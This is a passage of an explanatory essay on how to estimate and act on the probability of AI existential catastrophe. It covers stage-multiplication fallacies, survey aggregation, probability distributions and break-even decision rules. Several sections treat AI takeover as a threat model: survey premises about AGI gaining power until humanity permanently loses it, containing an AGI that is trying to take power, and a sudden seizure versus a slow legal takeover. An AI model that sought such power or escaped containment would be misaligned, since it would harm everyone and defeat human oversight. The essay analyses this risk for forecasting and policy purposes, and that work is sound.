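Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier called the misuse of such frameworks the multiple-stage fallacy. According to his account, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), people don't adjust the later probabilities enough for the success of the earlier steps, overlook other routes to the same result, and prefer middling numbers. He argues that these errors let anyone make an event look improbable by listing enough steps.

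Yudkowsky's main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the later stages using his initial view of Trump. If Trump had won the early stages, that would have shown Silver's view was wrong, and Trump's chances in the later stages would have been much better.

A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a project has ten steps and is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 30% chance at each. The first step then has a 62.5% chance of success. A forecaster who uses that figure for all ten steps gets a 0.9% chance that the whole project succeeds. The correct answer is about 30%, because the project has a 50% chance of being easy, an easy project has a 60% chance of passing every step, and a hard one has almost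 no chance. After three successes, she should be 97% sure that the project is easy and give the fourth step a 93% chance, not 62.5%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had avoided this danger. They assumed, for instance, that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also had reason to lower some probabilities, because governments that see AGI coming would be more likely to regulate it or go to war over it. So the later steps in their model need not approach certainty the way they do in the invented case.

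Still, the adjustments may be too small. The cost of running AGI and the number of chips it needs both depend on how much computing it takes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If the price has already fallen below $25 an hour, AGI probably needs relatively little computing, so a 46% chance of then producing enough chips looks low. Timing also links other steps. If the algorithms arrive in 2030, there is time for slow learning, better robots and recovery from a depression, but if they arrive in 2041, almost any setback is enough to miss the deadline.

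Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied to the second accusation by saying that their steps were generic enough to cover every likely route. But AI would not strictly need to learn faster than humans if the algorithms arrived early, because people learn most jobs within a few years. Very capable AI might also manage with mediocre robots, or design better ones. The steps about wars and depressions are less open to this complaint. They assumed a 10% chance of a depression within twenty years and a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past 2043, which gives their 5% chance of such a delay.

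The third objection is that people may be too reluctant to give individual steps high probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found it difficult to get an overall probability above 10% without using numbers that felt unreasonably high, and reaching 10% across ten steps takes an average of about 79% per step. But someone uneasy about going above 80% would give a low probability to any event split into ten steps, including the safe delivery of a letter. Each stage of a letter's journey has a chance of success well above 99%, and we know that only because so many letters arrive.

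Middling probabilities are a problem for Dung's upper bound too. One method multiplies the probabilities of premises and the other multiplies the probabilities of failures, so adding steps with middling probabilities lowers both estimates of doom. Splitting survival into steps instead raises the estimate. If survival required five separate successes and each had an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 33% chance of surviving. People who want a high or low figure can therefore get it by choosing which outcome to split up.

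### The case for decomposing anyway

Carlsmith gave similar warnings about his own argument. He thought people might fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, and that reluctance to give very high probabilities would make the total depend on the number of premises. As a check, he wrote a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that humanity would be fine, and again got a risk of about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he had tried to make the numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six premises.

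He added that a short argument can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen. An experiment described by the blog Farnam Street suggests that people do overlook this. Participants could bet on an event with an even chance, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of success was only 48%. Someone who judges a long chain of events as a whole may therefore overestimate its probability, which is the opposite of the error Yudkowsky described.

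The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, but the evidence for this is thin. Yudkowsky's two examples were Silver's forecast and Kaufman's calculation of the chance that doctors could one day revive a person frozen after death, and nobody knows yet whether Kaufman's answer was too low. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and saw only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine fully what would follow if the earlier steps succeeded. He also agreed that an early version of his model had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure.

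Kaufman defended the method by pointing to how companies estimate the share of potential customers who will eventually buy something. They multiply the shares that get through each stage, which he says works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a company can count the people at each stage, whereas for Carlsmith's model there is some evidence about the first premise and very little about the fifth.

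Whether splitting helps also depends on whether a forecaster's errors are related. Unrelated errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. With six steps of similar difficulty, multiplying the estimates is then more accurate than guessing directly, as long as the typical error per step, measured on a logarithmic scale, is less than about 40% of the error in the direct guess. If the forecaster instead underestimates every step by 10% of its true value, the errors compound, and the result is only about 53% of the right answer.

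Even when the product is no more accurate than a guess, the steps show what a person's estimate depends on. Suppose two people both put the total risk at 5%. One uses Carlsmith's figures, with p at 65% and q at 7.9%. The other thinks this kind of AI will probably not arrive by 2070 but would be very dangerous if it did, with p at 7.9% and q at 65%. If it arrives in 2035, the first person should raise their estimate to about 8%, and the second to 65%.

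## What changes if each uncertain input is given a distribution?

Carlsmith and the others who split the risk into steps mostly gave each step a single probability, even when they were very unsure of it. A forecaster can instead give each uncertain input a probability distribution, which states how likely she thinks each possible value is. The best-known example of how this can change a result comes from the Drake equation.

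### The chance of an empty galaxy

The galaxy has so many stars that we would expect intelligent life to be common, yet nobody has found any sign of aliens. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were known facts.

They began with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

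Sandberg and colleagues then drew a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the nine values, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but half of the results were below about nine and a few were in the thousands. In Scott Alexander's simpler version of the point, God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

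For the real equation, they first picked one published estimate per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. The mean number of civilisations in our galaxy was 53 million and the median was 100, but there was a 30% chance that the number was below 1, which in practice means that we are alone. They then replaced the published estimates with distributions based on their own reading of the science. The mean fell to 27 million and the median to 0.32, and the chance that we are alone rose to 52% for the galaxy and was 38% for the observable universe.

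Most of this comes from one factor, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life begins a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was 41%.

### Froolow's survey

In 2022 a health economist who writes under the name Froolow applied the same method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's essay contest. Froolow started from Carlsmith's six premises. Because the contest asked about the risk if somebody builds AGI, Froolow dropped the premise that such systems are feasible. Froolow also added a question to exclude catastrophes that people cause deliberately. The result therefore estimates q, not the total risk.

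Forty-two people answered the survey, mostly readers of websites that often discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each answer assumes that somebody builds AGI and that the statements above it are true.

| Statement | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
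| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Most of the gap between the experts and the whole group comes from the fifth statement, on whether people could stop a dangerous AGI. When Froolow asked directly for the overall risk, the averages were 23.2% for everyone and 39.1% for the experts, both somewhat above the products.

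Froolow then went back to the individual answers. A program picked one person's answer to the first question at random, then an answer to the second, probably from somebody else, and so on for all six questions, and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

The results are lopsided because a probability can fall to a tenth or a hundredth of its previous value but cannot rise above 100%, so a high answer to one question cannot make up for a low answer to another. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product drops to 1.3%.

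Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and for 5,000 numbers it is the 5,000th root. Froolow averaged odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, was about 9.6%. The choice of mean mattered for the contest because the Future Fund had offered a prize for moving its estimate from 15% down to 7%, and only the geometric mean was below 7%.

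### Which average to bet on

Several readers objected that the geometric mean is the wrong average here. Suppose q is 0.1 and p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.61, perhaps depending on whether AGI needs a new scientific idea. In 1,000 such cases, AGI arrives in 5 of the 500 with the low p and 305 of the 500 with the high p. The total is 310, which matches the arithmetic mean of p, 0.31. Catastrophe follows in 31 of those 310 cases, so R is 31 in 1,000, or 3.1%.

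The geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.61 is about 0.078, which gives an R of only 0.8%. An insurer who priced an ordinary loss this way would charge $8 for every $1,000 of cover and pay out $31 on average. For a single event, an uncertain probability can therefore be replaced by its arithmetic mean, so a forecaster who has to bet on catastrophe, or decide how much to spend on preventing it, should use 3.1%.

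Taking the geometric mean of the odds does not avoid the problem. A reader of the essay imagined flipping two coins, one fair and the other equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The second coin has a 50% chance of heads overall, so the chance of two heads is 25%. That chance is 1% if the second coin is biased towards tails and 49% if it is biased towards heads, and the geometric mean of the odds in those two cases gives about 9% instead of 25%.

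The geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's opinions about the same question. In some tests, the geometric mean of forecasters' odds has predicted events better than the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. Froolow had this use in mind and called 1.6% the community's best guess. But Froolow also described the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in, and if they are separate possibilities, we should take their arithmetic mean.

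Even if the results are opinions, nobody held most of them, because the program had mixed answers from different people. The same survey gives very different estimates of q depending on when one averages the answers and how:

| Method | Estimate of q |
|---|---|
| Average each question by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
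| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The table suggests that the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using different averages at different stages, although Froolow presented it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions gives about 9.7%, almost the same as the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 mixed results. This is expected, because when factors vary independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. The random draws show how widely the results vary, but they don't lower the average risk.

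### Why the Drake equation is different

In the Drake equation, distributions also left the average number of civilisations unchanged, at least in the invented example. They made such a difference because Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know the chance that the number is zero. If the expected number is N, this chance is about exp(−N), which is practically zero whether N is 100 or 10 million, but close to 1 if N is one millionth. Draws with an extremely low N therefore add a lot to the chance of an empty galaxy, and draws with an extremely high N cannot offset this. The 21% in their example is in effect the arithmetic mean of this chance over all the draws. Applying their method to Froolow's data would mean taking the arithmetic mean of the chance of catastrophe, which is 9.6%.

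R = p × q is linear in p, since doubling p always doubles R. But forecasters often calculate p from an uncertain hazard rate, using a formula that is curved. Suppose the yearly hazard of AGI is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Someone who puts the average hazard, 5.5%, into the formula gets a 73% chance of AGI within 24 years. The correct method is to calculate p for each hazard, which gives 21% and 91%, and take the mean, 56%. The spread matters because once the hazard is high enough to make AGI nearly certain, raising it further adds little to p. So a forecaster who is unsure of the hazard and uses only her best guess will tend to make p too high.

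### What the spread is good for

Froolow cared more about the distribution than about its average, and used the example of a house to explain why. A buyer hears that a house in the neighbourhood has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that the risk is 50% if one bad electrician did the wiring, and 1% if anyone else did. For the average to be 10%, there must be about an 18% chance that the bad electrician did the wiring.

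The buyer would be right to bet as if her house had a 10% chance of fire this year, but no house on the street actually has that risk. If the bad electrician worked on hers, she should replace the wiring or sell. Otherwise she can mostly ignore the risk. It is therefore worth paying to find out who did the wiring, which would be pointless if every house had the same 10% risk.

The spread also determines how much she should learn from experience. If there is a fire in the first year, the chance that the bad electrician did the wiring rises to 92%, and the risk for the next year rises to about 46%. If there is no fire, the next year's risk falls to about 6%. If she had known the risk was exactly 10%, it would have stayed at 10% in either case.

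The same is true of p. If a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.61, and AI then does something that is four times as likely if the higher figure is right, her mean p should rise from 31% to 49%. With q = 0.1, her total risk would rise from 3.1% to 4.9%. Using a distribution also answers part of the case for imprecise probability, because it can distinguish a coin known to be fair from an untested one without using a range. After seeing each coin land heads three times in a row, someone who began by considering every bias of the untested coin equally likely will give it an 80% chance of heads on the next toss, but she will still give the fair coin 50%.

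Evidence has the largest effect on the most uncertain inputs. When Sandberg and colleagues took into account that nobody has detected aliens, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rose from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which searches and which theories of space travel they included. The median fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of at least seven, and in one version by a factor of 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by at most about half. On these distributions, the lack of detected aliens is mainly a sign that life is rare, although people sometimes take it as a sign that civilisations like ours soon destroy themselves.

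Froolow recommended that funders make separate plans for a high-risk and a low-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one we live in. In the high-risk world, it could be worth giving up a large part of the economic benefit of AGI. The most informative question was whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to take power.

This advice depends on what the spread in the survey represents. One reader compared two imaginary respondents. The first thinks survival is a matter of luck, with a 50% chance whatever we find out. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and considers the two equally likely. The second person could learn a great deal from research and the first nothing, but both would answer 50%. Froolow asked for single probabilities, so the spread comes from disagreement between people. It does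 not show how uncertain each person was, or whether further research could settle the matter.

### When the inputs are related

When the program picked each answer separately, it treated the answers as unrelated. The effect of this assumption can be large. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If they are independent, the four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, and their mean is 0.25. If the two factors are always high together or low together, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean is 0.41. If one is always high when the other is low, the product is always 0.09. In general:

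mean of (p × q) = mean of p × mean of q + covariance of p and q

The covariance measures how much the two inputs vary together. It is zero if they are independent. Here it is 0.16 when they move together and −0.16 when they move in opposite directions.

The covariance of p and q could be positive or negative. If fast progress leaves less time for alignment research, then the worlds where AGI is likely to arrive within the window are also the more dangerous ones. Suppose p is 0.61 or 0.01 as before, and q is 0.16 when p is high and 0.04 when it is low. The mean of q is still 0.1, but R is 4.9% instead of 3.1%. If the quickest route to AGI were also the safest, for instance because it copied the human brain and human values with it, the two values of q would swap and R would be 1.3%.

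A critic of Froolow's essay thought that the survey answers were probably related in a similar way. If one person gives all six steps a 10% chance and another gives them all 99%, their estimates of the risk are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a program mixes their answers at random, the mean risk is 2.6%, because most combinations contain several of the optimist's low numbers. Mixing the answers assumes that the optimist might be right about some steps and the pessimist about others. But if a person bases all six answers on one theory of AI, those answers are more likely to be right or wrong together.

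Froolow agreed that this was the strongest objection to the method as applied to AI, but found only modest correlations in the survey and thought the conclusion would hold despite them. But most of the low answers came from a few people. Ten of the 42 respondents gave a total of 19 answers below 10%, and five of them gave 14 of those. If the 19 answers had been scattered at random, probably nobody would have given three or more, but three people did.

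In the table above, the arithmetic mean is 17.3% when each person's answers stay together and 9.6% when the program mixes them. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a few low answers. At another reader's suggestion, Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk results were still common, but far fewer were extremely low.

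Sandberg and colleagues treated the factors in the Drake equation as independent, but noted that strong enough correlations between them can change arguments of this kind. They checked two possible causes of correlation, the spread of life from one planet to another and bursts of radiation that sterilise many planets at once, and found that the effect was modest.

### The MTAIR model

The group Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) built an interactive model for trying these calculations in a web browser. It uses Carlsmith's argument, including the premise about feasibility, so it estimates total risk. Users set the probability of each of the six premises with a slider, for whatever deadline they have in mind. They can then compare their results with those of the people Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report, and decide how much weight to give each.

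The user can also put a distribution around each probability. The group fitted these distributions to the spread of the reviewers' estimates. For one selection of reviewers, the distribution for the first premise, which is the closest to p, was almost flat between 0% and 100%. Its mean was about 50%, so the total risk was about half the product of the other five probabilities.

Finally, the user can give some weight to arguments that do not rely on the six premises. Some compare AI with wider groups of cases, such as past predictions of disaster or forecasts of new technology. Another compares AI to a new species that might displace humans.

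In the model, Carlsmith's estimate of total risk is 5% when his probabilities have no spread. As the user widens the distributions to make those probabilities less certain, the median risk falls to about 0.75%. The mean falls only slightly, and only because the group kept the median of each input fixed. The group concluded that the lower median did not reflect a lower risk, because the probability of a single catastrophe is the mean.

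The group also pointed out that the illusion can make the risk look higher instead of lower. In the example of two factors that are each 0.1 or 0.9, the median product is 0.09. If the factors are steps on the way to catastrophe, the median risk is 9%. If they are things that must both go right for humanity to survive, the median chance of survival is 9% and the median risk is 91%. The mean risks in the two cases are 25% and 75%, the same as if each factor were 0.5. So a forecaster who relies on medians can make the same uncertainty look reassuring or frightening by choosing whether to split catastrophe or survival into steps.

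The model treats the six premises as independent, so it can't show the effect of correlation. The user also can't change the list of steps, and adding a distribution doesn't fix a badly chosen premise. At a workshop on the model, for example, participants complained that the later premises lump together very different events, such as a sudden seizure of power and a slow takeover by legal means. They found it hard to say how likely AI was to do a trillion dollars of damage before taking control, because in some of these cases it might do no visible damage until then.

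### Whether a distribution answers the objection

A critic who thinks nobody can defend a value of p will probably think nobody can defend a distribution for it either. In a thought experiment that supports this view, a cosmologist has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a computer simulation that somebody will switch off. He says only that the probability could be of any order of magnitude from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ up to 1, and treats all hundred orders of magnitude as equally likely. The median of his distribution is 1 in 10⁵⁰, but the mean is about 1 in 230. A journalist calculates the mean correctly and reports it as the famous cosmologist's estimate of the risk, even though he has no idea what the risk is.

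About nine tenths of that figure comes from the 1% chance that the cosmologist assigned to the highest order of magnitude, between 10% and 100%. If he had started the scale at 1 in 10¹⁰ instead, the mean would have been about 1 in 23. The arithmetic is sound, so if he rejects the mean, he should also reject the distribution. He chose it because it looked humble, and he probably never believed that there was a 1% chance of such a high risk.

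A forecaster who knows nothing about p and chooses a distribution to express her ignorance faces the same problem as with the principle of indifference. The mean depends on which quantity she spreads her credence over and where she sets the limits, even in a more elaborate calculation.

Using a distribution therefore moves the objection to the choice of distribution, but that problem is a little easier. If p and q are independent, the forecaster needs only the mean of p to calculate R, so she does not have to defend the distribution's exact shape. The published forecasts also limit the mean, if she has reason to take them seriously. The forecasts for 2050 that were not based only on the record of failure ran from 40% to a little above 90%, so any weighted average of them lies in that range. If she also gives a 20% chance to the view that machines will never match human thought, the range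 falls to between 32% and about 75%. With q = 0.1, R is then between 3.2% and about 7.5%.

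## Which decisions depend on the missing number?

A total risk between 3.2% and 7.5% is vague, but it can be enough to act on. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may make the same choice at a 40% chance of rain as at 70%. The objection's last claim, that the calculation is useless if nobody can pin down p, is true only of decisions that would change within the range of reasonable values.

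### The break-even probability

Suppose a safety measure costs c, and lowers the conditional risk q by d if somebody builds AGI. A catastrophe would be a loss of L, in the same units as the cost. If the measure has no effect unless AGI arrives, its expected benefit is p × d × L, and it is worth its cost when:

p > c / (d × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If L is 100 units and d is 0.05, so that q falls from, say, 10% to 5%, the expected benefit is 5p. The table shows three measures with this effect but different costs, for values of p between 0.05 and 0.6.

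| Cost | Break-even p | Net benefit if p = 0.05 | Net benefit if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | −3.25 | −0.5 |

Two people whose estimates of p differ twelvefold should both buy the first measure and both refuse the third. They can disagree about the second, but to settle that they need to know only whether p is above or below 10%. Apart from the estimates based on the record of failure and the question about occupations, the forecasts for 2050 described earlier were all at least 40%, so anyone who trusts those forecasts should buy the second measure too. The lowest forecast for 2030 was about 10%, which leaves more room for disagreement about that measure.

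The formula contains neither q nor R. Someone who puts q at 50% and someone who puts it at 10% should make the same choice if they agree that the measure would lower it by five percentage points. They need to estimate d, which may be harder to find than p. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% forecast of some event is little help in judging whether a particular action would change that probability. They think this is one reason governments have made so little use of forecasts.

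A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* took this worry further. One can judge a plan for deflecting asteroids by comparing the estimated risk under the plan with the risk if nobody does anything. For AI, it is hard to say what "nobody does anything" means, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product people want. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, since a government can compare two particular policies without knowing what would happen with no safety work. But a careless guess at d does as much damage as a careless guess at p. If d is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the break-even probability of the cheapest measure rises from 4% to 20%.

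Some decisions do not depend on p. Suppose a foundation has already set aside a budget for AI safety and has to choose between two research programmes of equal cost, one of which would lower q by 0.05 and the other by 0.02. The first is better whatever p and L are, because both benefits are multiplied by the same numbers. But if the first programme needs ten years to produce results, the choice also depends on how likely AGI is to arrive before then.

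Other measures, such as a limit on computing power, are meant to make AGI less likely to arrive in the window. If such a measure lowers p by a known amount, the benefit is that amount multiplied by q and L, so q becomes the missing number. The measure's downsides also include the loss of any good AGI would have done.

### Setting the thresholds first

Aryeh Englander, who has worked on the MTAIR model, recommends first asking at what values of p(doom) people would change their decisions. Someone might leave AI alone below one value, accept burdensome restrictions above it, and consider extreme measures only above a much higher one. The next step is to estimate a rough plausible range for p(doom) from data, models and expert opinion. If no threshold falls inside that range, the analysis can stop. For example, if the thresholds are 10% and 90% and every plausible estimate lies between them,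 a more precise figure would not change the decision.

If a threshold does fall inside the range, he asks whether more analysis would be worth the effort before he splits the problem into smaller questions. He applies the same test to each question and drops any whose answer could not affect the decision. This reverses the usual order, in which forecasters produce a number and leave others to find a use for it.

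The second measure in the table shows how to judge whether more analysis is worthwhile. Suppose a government thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.6. Buying the measure has an average net benefit of 1.125. If the government could find out p first, it would buy only when p was high, which would raise the average to 1.25. It should pay up to 0.125 to find out. For the other two measures, knowing p is worth nothing, because the government would make the same choice at either value.

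Englander admits that the thresholds are hard to set. They depend on how much people value what they would give up, how much risk they will tolerate, and how well the proposed measures would work. People who agree on the probability can still want different policies because they disagree about these things.

### Rules for choosing under a range

The calculation of what the answer is worth used a probability for each value of p. Someone who has only a range for p, and won't say which parts of it are more likely, needs a different kind of decision rule. The three best-known rules lead to different decisions about the measure that costs 0.5. The table shows the expected loss with and without each measure, including its cost, if q starts at 10%.

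| Option | Expected loss if p = 0.05 | Expected loss if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 6 |
| Buy the measure that costs 0.2 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Buy the measure that costs 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Buy the measure that costs 3.5 | 3.75 | 6.5 |

The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Elga accepted this rule as a solution to the problem with his two bets. Every option in the table does worst when p is 0.6, so a government that follows the rule acts as if AGI had a 60% chance of arriving. It buys the measures that cost 0.2 and 0.5 and rejects the one that costs 3.5.

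The second rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, is to take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The more cautious a person is, the more weight they give the worst case. In this example, a government should buy the 0.5 measure if it gives the worst case a weight of more than about 9%. But choosing a weight amounts to choosing a value of p. Equal weights, for instance, have the same effect as setting p at 0.325, the middle of the range, so Elga's objection to acting on the midpoint applies here too.

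The third rule is to reject an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. Doing nothing is worse than buying the 0.2 measure at every p, so the government must not do nothing when that measure is on offer. It must also refuse the 3.5 measure. It may buy or refuse the 0.5 measure, because each choice is better at some values of p. Of the three rules, this one best reflects what the range supports, but it doesn't settle the one decision that depends on the missing number. The government can make that decision on other grounds, such as whether the measure is popular or easy to reverse.

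People who favour precaution about AI often rely on something like the worst-case rule. The rule gives clear advice in the table because the measures there can only reduce the risk. Suppose instead that the 0.5 measure might backfire, perhaps by moving research to less careful developers, and that its effect on q could range from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of two. Its worst-case loss would then be 7.7, compared with 6 for doing nothing, so a government following the same rule would reject it. Whether precaution favours restricting AI or leaving it alone therefore depends on which possible harms people include.

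### Robust decision making

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for problems like the reservoir mentioned at the start. Analysts use a computer to test each proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, which combine different values of everything they are unsure about. They do this without first agreeing on a forecast. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most of these futures, even if another plan would do better in any particular one.

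In the example, an analyst using this method would vary d as well as p. The 0.2 measure, which seemed safe at every p in the range, fails when p × d is below 0.002. If d is 0.01, it fails whenever p is below 20%. The analyst would then ask what sort of future makes d so low, and whether a different design would avoid the failure.

She might also change the 0.5 measure so that most of the cost comes later. Suppose the government could spend 0.1 on preparations now and another 0.6 only once AGI was clearly about to arrive, with the same effect on q. The total cost if AGI arrives would rise to 0.7, but the break-even probability would fall from 10% to about 2.3%, so the measure would be worth its cost across the whole range of p.

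People who use the method often look for a plan that is good enough in as many futures as possible. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, and *Tough Enough?* (2022), by Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, examines and defends it. Suppose an expected loss of 3 or less counts as good enough. Doing nothing meets that standard when p is 0.3 or lower, the 0.5 measure meets it when p is 0.5 or lower, and the 3.5 measure never meets it. The 0.5 measure is therefore the most robust of the three.

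Mogensen and Thorstad considered two difficulties with robust satisficing. One is that the rule may rely on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. The comparison above counts the range of p from 0.3 to 0.5 in the measure's favour, but it is hard to say why the length of that range matters unless values of p within it have some chance of being right. The other is why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the most robust plan that also does best. Part of their answer draws on voting theory. If we imagine each possible probability as a committee member, robust satisficing resembles an election in which members approve every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins.

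The choice of standard also matters. If the expected loss must be 0.6 or less, doing nothing meets the standard when p is 0.06 or less, and the 0.5 measure never meets it. Doing nothing therefore does better under a very demanding standard, because no option can meet that standard unless AGI is unlikely to arrive. This result is strange, and it means analysts should report how their conclusions change with the standard.

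### How low should the bar be?

The examples so far used a modest L. If L is ten times larger, every break-even probability is ten times smaller, and the 3.5 measure is worth taking whenever p is above 7%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that people discussing AI often forget that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in the journal Nature that had urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing.

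Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and argued for hours against the launch. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100 per launch.

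Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill all eight billion people. About 100,000 flights take off each day and about three a year have a serious accident, which is roughly one in 10 million. He proposes this rate as an upper limit. If p is 0.05, the total risk stays below that limit only if q is below two in a million. Nearly everyone who estimates q puts it far higher, so on Price's view the dispute about p doesn't affect whether to take the danger seriously.

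The comparison with flying is loose, since people accept the risk of a flight in exchange for its benefits, and Price sets his limit without counting the possible benefits of AI. His argument is also more convincing about whether the risk deserves attention than about what policy should follow. Studying a danger costs little, so even a tiny probability of disaster can justify it. Closing down an industry costs far more, and a probability high enough to justify study may be much too low to justify a shutdown.

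Price answers two objections. The first is that the engineers had evidence about the seals, while nobody has comparable evidence about AI. He replies that this is a difference of degree, because no one had run large statistical trials on the shuttle either. Risk managers often have to use contested probabilities based on expert judgment, since doing nothing is also a choice.

The second objection is Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand anything by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem in general, but thinks it is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That reply works for readers who trust those claims, but his opponents dispute whether to trust them.

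Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning of this kind with Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They point out that with billions of lives at stake, a risk of just 1% would seem to justify multiplying government spending on AI safety many times over, and perhaps stopping AI development altogether. They think it unwise to base such large decisions on a number that has no method behind it. They are more comfortable with using forecasts for lower-stakes decisions, such as how a government prepares for workers to lose their jobs.

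Price and his opponents both argue from the burden of proof. Price uses two examples to show that those who would dismiss the danger from AI need very strong evidence. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Courts make the prosecution prove its case, because punishing an innocent person is such a serious mistake. But the court example helps Narayanan and Kapoor at least as much, since they worry about a state that uses its power over people without proving its case. Both sides could agree that governments should fund research and monitoring on weak evidence but need much stronger evidence to forbid something.

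Break-even analysis also makes the demand for public justification easier to meet. A government that adopts the 0.5 measure only has to convince sceptics that p is above 10%, not that it is 32.5%, and many people who would reject any exact figure might accept this threshold. The government would still have to defend its estimates of d and L, and d is likely to be the most controversial for a coercive policy.

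Englander doubted Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, because the same uncertainty applies to that claim. He added that this does not show restrictions are a good idea. He also accepted the advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they should not also have to help if the risk is high.

A policy that is worthwhile even when p is close to zero must have other benefits that outweigh its cost. Better computer security might, because it also protects people from ordinary criminals. If the measure that costs 0.5 had other benefits worth 0.3, its net cost would be 0.2 and its break-even probability would fall to 4%. A government that accepts only policies with a break-even probability of zero would still reject it, and would give up a net benefit of 2.8 if p turned out to be 0.6. That government would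 in effect be using the lowest possible estimate of p, which is no more neutral than using the highest.

### When the loss has no limit

In the simple model, R can't exceed q, but L has no comparable limit. With R at 4%, counting only the people alive today gave an expected loss of 320 million lives. If L also includes a million billion possible future people, the expected loss is 40 trillion lives. That is about 125,000 times as many, so the choice of whom to count in L affects the result far more than the twelvefold disagreement about p.

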